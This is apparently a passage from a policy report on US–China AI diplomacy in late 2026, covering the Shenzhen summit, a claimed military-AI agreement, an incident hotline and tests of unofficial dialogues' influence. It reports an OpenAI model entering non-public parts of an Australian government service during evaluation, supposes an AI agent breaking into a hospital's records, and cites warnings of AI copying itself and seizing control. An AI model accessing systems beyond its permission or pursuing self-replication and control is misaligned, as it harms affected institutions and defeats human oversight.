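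Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a two-day economic summit of Pacific leaders. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for closer communication to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account does not mention military AI, the incident channel or a date for further talks. The presidents agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, which might include AI.

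Bessent made a more specific claim on CNBC the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he listed an agreement on military AI among the main achievements of the trip. But he described it in two ways, saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement. The first version would cover a drone's choice of target, while a general could satisfy the second by approving a campaign at the start and leaving the rest to machines. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news article, points out that the American administration has not explained which it means.

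No written statement released after the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government had explained how the agreement would work by 28 November, when *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) described it. For now, it is known only from one American official's account of a private conversation. Xi's published remark about human control is compatible with that account but much vaguer. The Lima statement is better evidence of an agreement because both governments put it in writing.

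The governments had also planned another session of the AI dialogue for November. On 24 November, five days after the presidents met, the newspaper Caixin still described that session as due in November, so the Shenzhen meeting was probably not meant to replace it. The description accompanied an opinion article, Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), which proposed that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The Taiwanese outlet udn reported that the governments had settled on 27 November, but it named no source, and neither the date nor the session itself seems to have been publicly confirmed since.

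Competition over chips continued throughout. The new American rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies took effect on the day the presidents met, but at least in this case neither leader let a dispute over technology stop a conversation that included AI safety.

### Why official talks fail

Governments have not always kept disputes separate. After Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled or suspended eight kinds of contact at once. Suspending a dialogue is a convenient punishment because it does not reduce trade and the government can reverse it at any time.

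Climate talks resumed after Biden and Xi met that November, but talks under the two militaries' maritime safety agreement, which is meant to prevent dangerous encounters at sea and in the air, did not resume until April 2024. The military talks continue, and Arab News' *China, US hold annual maritime military safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) describes the latest session.

Placing the AI dialogue within the trade consultations may protect it from this kind of suspension, since China has its own reasons to keep talking about tariffs. But it also makes the dialogue depend on the trade relationship. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the truce collapses, Bessent and He will have little time for model testing. And because the same two men are responsible for both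 export controls and the AI talks, it is harder to keep the two subjects separate, as MacCarthy and Schonander advised.

The hotline call that China refused during the balloon incident of February 2023 shows a different weakness. The Chinese defence ministry later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a call. The equipment worked, but the two sides disagreed about whether bad relations were a reason to use a hotline or to refuse it. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy at the White House, had already complained in 2021 that hotline calls rang for hours in an empty room.

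An AI incident might strain a hotline even more. The receiving government would be hearing from the country whose AI system had just damaged its own country, and it might suspect that the call was part of an attack.

The 2015 promise not to steal trade secrets by hacking is harder to judge. Kimmel calls it unenforceable, but the security company FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen sharply. FireEye also found that the fall had begun in 2014, before the promise was made. That same year, the United States charged five Chinese officers with hacking, and Xi was reorganising the armed forces. The agreement therefore cannot have started the decline, though it may have helped to keep the number of break-ins down for a while.

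Mismatched ministries cause less visible failures. Bessent and He have the seniority that the Geneva delegations lacked, and they meet often. But the Treasury does not test AI models. In the American government, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation does that. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the export controls. In China, several ministries and the internet regulator share the work. If the American side brings people who run tests and the Chinese side brings trade negotiators, or the reverse, each can conclude that the other was not serious.

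The problem is worse for the military agreement that Bessent described, because neither Bessent nor He can give orders to the military. The Pentagon and the Chinese military would have to decide what human involvement means and write it into their own rules, and nothing public shows that either has begun.

### What an incident channel would need

EconoTimes found no public information on who would staff the new channel, which incidents would qualify or what a government should do after receiving a warning. It cites an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by Christopher LaRoche, who fears that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

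A government can warn others only about incidents it has heard of, so both countries need a domestic duty to report. Since January 2026, California has required developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports go to the state's emergency office, which has no channel to Beijing. China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give operators of critical systems only an hour to report a serious one. But the rules cover attacks, faults and leaks in computer networks, so a company might not think of them when its own AI agent misbehaves on somebody else's network.

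Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's records system on a Monday, and the company notices on Thursday. If the company takes the full 15 days to report the break-in, China will have had 18 days to investigate before the American government knows about it. By then, Chinese investigators may have traced the break-in to the United States and concluded that a spy agency was responsible.

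The threshold for a warning is harder to set. If it is too low, staff will receive so many messages that they stop reading them carefully, and each message will reveal something about the sender's systems to a rival. A high threshold based only on damage could miss the cases most likely to cause a misunderstanding. For example, EconoTimes reported that in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached anyone's personal records. The harm was minor, but if the service had been Chinese, officials in Beijing would have had good reason to suspect the American government.

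A better threshold might therefore require that the system acted outside its operator's control and that the effects either reached the other country or could look like an attack by a state. The Australian case would meet both conditions if it happened in China. A chatbot that gave Americans dangerous medical advice would meet neither, however serious the harm. The governments would still have to decide what to do about incidents in third countries, where the first warning should presumably go to the country affected.

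The message should be short. The receiving government needs to know which system was involved, whether anyone still controls it, which of its own networks are at risk and whom to call back. The sender should be able to give this information without admitting legal responsibility, or company and government lawyers will delay the message.

Finally, a message needs a competent reader. Two Cold War channels are useful models. The Moscow-Washington hotline of 1963 carried text, which left less room for mistakes than a telephone call through interpreters, and operators tested it every hour. In 1987 the two governments agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, where staff worked around the clock and exchanged routine notices about missile tests and inspections. Because they handled ordinary messages every week, they would have known how to handle an urgent one. If an AI channel is used only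 in emergencies, the people operating it will have no experience with it when one occurs.

Engineers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could advise the American officials on duty. The most likely Chinese equivalent is CNCERT, the national centre for computer emergencies, which already exchanges warnings with foreign counterparts. Both would need authority to send a first warning before their ministers agree on what it means. After 2023, this may be the hardest condition for Beijing to accept. Kyle Chan of Brookings, also cited by EconoTimes, suggests cooperation could begin with sharing limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. Regular test messages about invented incidents would fit that description.

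### How unofficial groups reach officials

Briefings are the most direct route to governments. The American group that met Chinese experts in Thailand briefed Pentagon staff before and after its trip. The briefing before the trip was probably more important, because officials could say which questions they wanted answered. Presidents' staff usually settle the wording of a summit statement well before the leaders arrive, so an idea that reaches them during the week of the summit is too late.

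A good briefing can fit on one page. It should name the decision the official could make and explain what experts from the other country objected to. The objections are useful because officials get recommendations from many people, few of whom have discussed them with Chinese engineers. The American and Chinese participants should also take the same text home. If they give different accounts of what the group agreed, the two governments may find out when they compare notes, and will have less reason to listen next time.

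Privacy can limit a group's influence. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or prolong a war were still lacking. Brookings and Tsinghua have been writing such scenarios for years, but a group that publishes little can help only the people it briefs. Such a group could release an old scenario with the participants' names and decisions removed.

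Some participants already advise a government. Xue Lan of Tsinghua has chaired an expert committee on AI governance for China's science ministry, and Zhou Bowen's working group drafts safety standards. In the United States, people often move between think tanks and government. Chhabra, for example, worked at Brookings before he joined the National Security Council and went to Geneva. An adviser who has taken part in a dialogue can raise an idea many times and choose a good moment. But a Chinese adviser may have reason not to mention that the idea came from a discussion with Americans. Leaving this out protects the idea but makes its origin almost impossible to trace.

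Anyone can submit a public comment, though each one carries little weight. The White House received more than 10,000 when it prepared its AI plan in 2025. When China invited comments on its draft list of restricted technologies, a Chinese university would have been better placed than an American non-profit to explain how the list could affect joint safety research. Unlike a private conversation, a comment also leaves a dated public record of who proposed what.

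### A test of influence

Funders want to know whether a dialogue changed anything, and participants have an incentive to say it did. Four questions make such a claim easier to check. Did the idea appear in unofficial talks before governments took it up? Did an identifiable person carry it to those governments? Does the official text match the proposal in its details? What else could explain the decision?

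The answers can raise or lower confidence but are rarely conclusive. Participants in a private dialogue may have had an idea first without leaving any record. The dialogue may also have had an effect that the questions don't cover, such as persuading one government that the other was sincere.

| | Nuclear statement, 2024 | Claim that scientists' statements informed policy | Incident channel, 2026 |
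|---|---|---|---|
| First in unofficial talks? | Probably not | Yes for some combinations of ideas, no for most single ones | Partly |
| Identifiable carrier? | Yes, but an official one | Several candidates, no record | Several candidates, no record |
| Matching text? | Close to earlier American policy | Close in one Chinese document | Only in outline |
| Other explanations? | Strong | Strong | Strong |

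The idea behind the nuclear statement had a clear official route to Lima, although the statement is sometimes treated as a success for unofficial dialogue because experts from both countries had been discussing AI and nuclear risk since about 2019. In 2021 an American government commission on AI recommended that Washington commit itself to human control of nuclear weapons and ask Russia and China to do the same. The Pentagon adopted the policy in 2022, and in May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly urged Moscow and Beijing to follow.

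Unofficial talks could still have helped on the Chinese side. Experts who had played through a simulated nuclear crisis with Americans could have told their government that the proposal was not a trick. A Chinese memo from 2023 or 2024 recommending the commitment and citing those discussions would be strong evidence of this, but none is public. Chhabra's earlier job at Brookings is not proof by itself, since he could have found the idea in his own government's documents.

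Zhang Ya-Qin has claimed that the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety informed policy in China and elsewhere. The strongest evidence for this in China is the AI safety framework that the standards committee TC260 published in September 2024. It warned that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself and try to take control from humans. Six months earlier, the scientists in Beijing had proposed red lines against AI systems that copy themselves or increase their own power. The framework's warning closely resembles that proposal, and signatories such as Xue had access to officials.

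However, the drafters could have found the same dangers in published research. In March 2023, a year before the Beijing meeting, OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described tests of whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. Nobody has published an account of who put the passage into the framework. The claim about China is plausible, but a sceptic could reasonably reject it.

Outside China, the results vary by statement. The first came out a day before 28 countries and the European Union issued their declaration at the British AI summit. Diplomats had already negotiated the declaration, so the scientists can hardly have changed it. The evidence of influence is stronger for the Beijing statement. In May 2024, Zhipu was the only company from mainland China among the first sixteen to promise, at a summit in Seoul, to define levels of risk they considered intolerable. Its chief executive,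 Zhang Peng, had signed the Beijing red lines two months earlier, so the dialogue had at least included someone who could commit an organisation afterwards.

Even so, the British and South Korean governments had organised the Seoul commitment, and Anthropic had published its own risk thresholds in 2023. Zhang Peng may have signed both texts because he already held these views, or because both were good publicity. Asking him, or a colleague who worked on the commitment, would be a better way to find out than comparing more documents.

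The incident channel has a longer unofficial history. The scientists in Venice proposed in 2024 that national authorities cooperate on reporting incidents. Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment and others held their workshop on early warning in 2025, and Xiao Qian asked for better communication about incidents in May 2026, four months before the presidents agreed on the channel. But the governments could have thought of a hotline without outsiders. They had promised one for cybercrime in the 2015 agreement, and diplomats know the Cold War example.

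The most obvious rival explanation is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. It came too late to explain the presidents' agreement in May to talk about AI, but it could easily be why they wanted a channel for incidents by September. The earlier work might still have mattered, because officials who need a proposal quickly tend to use one that already exists.

Bessent's speech of 10 November to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations may be another link. A year earlier, participants in the committee's own dialogue had called for AI safety talks focused on testing. The speech shows that the committee has access to the Treasury Secretary, but he may not have read the proposal, and by 2026 many people were recommending exchanges about testing.

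If the governments publish their threshold for a warning, its wording may provide better evidence. General words such as "serious incident" could have many sources, so a distinctive detail would be much stronger evidence. If an official text defined a catastrophe by the 20 per cent figure in the American experts' glossary, for example, the drafters would almost certainly have taken it from there.
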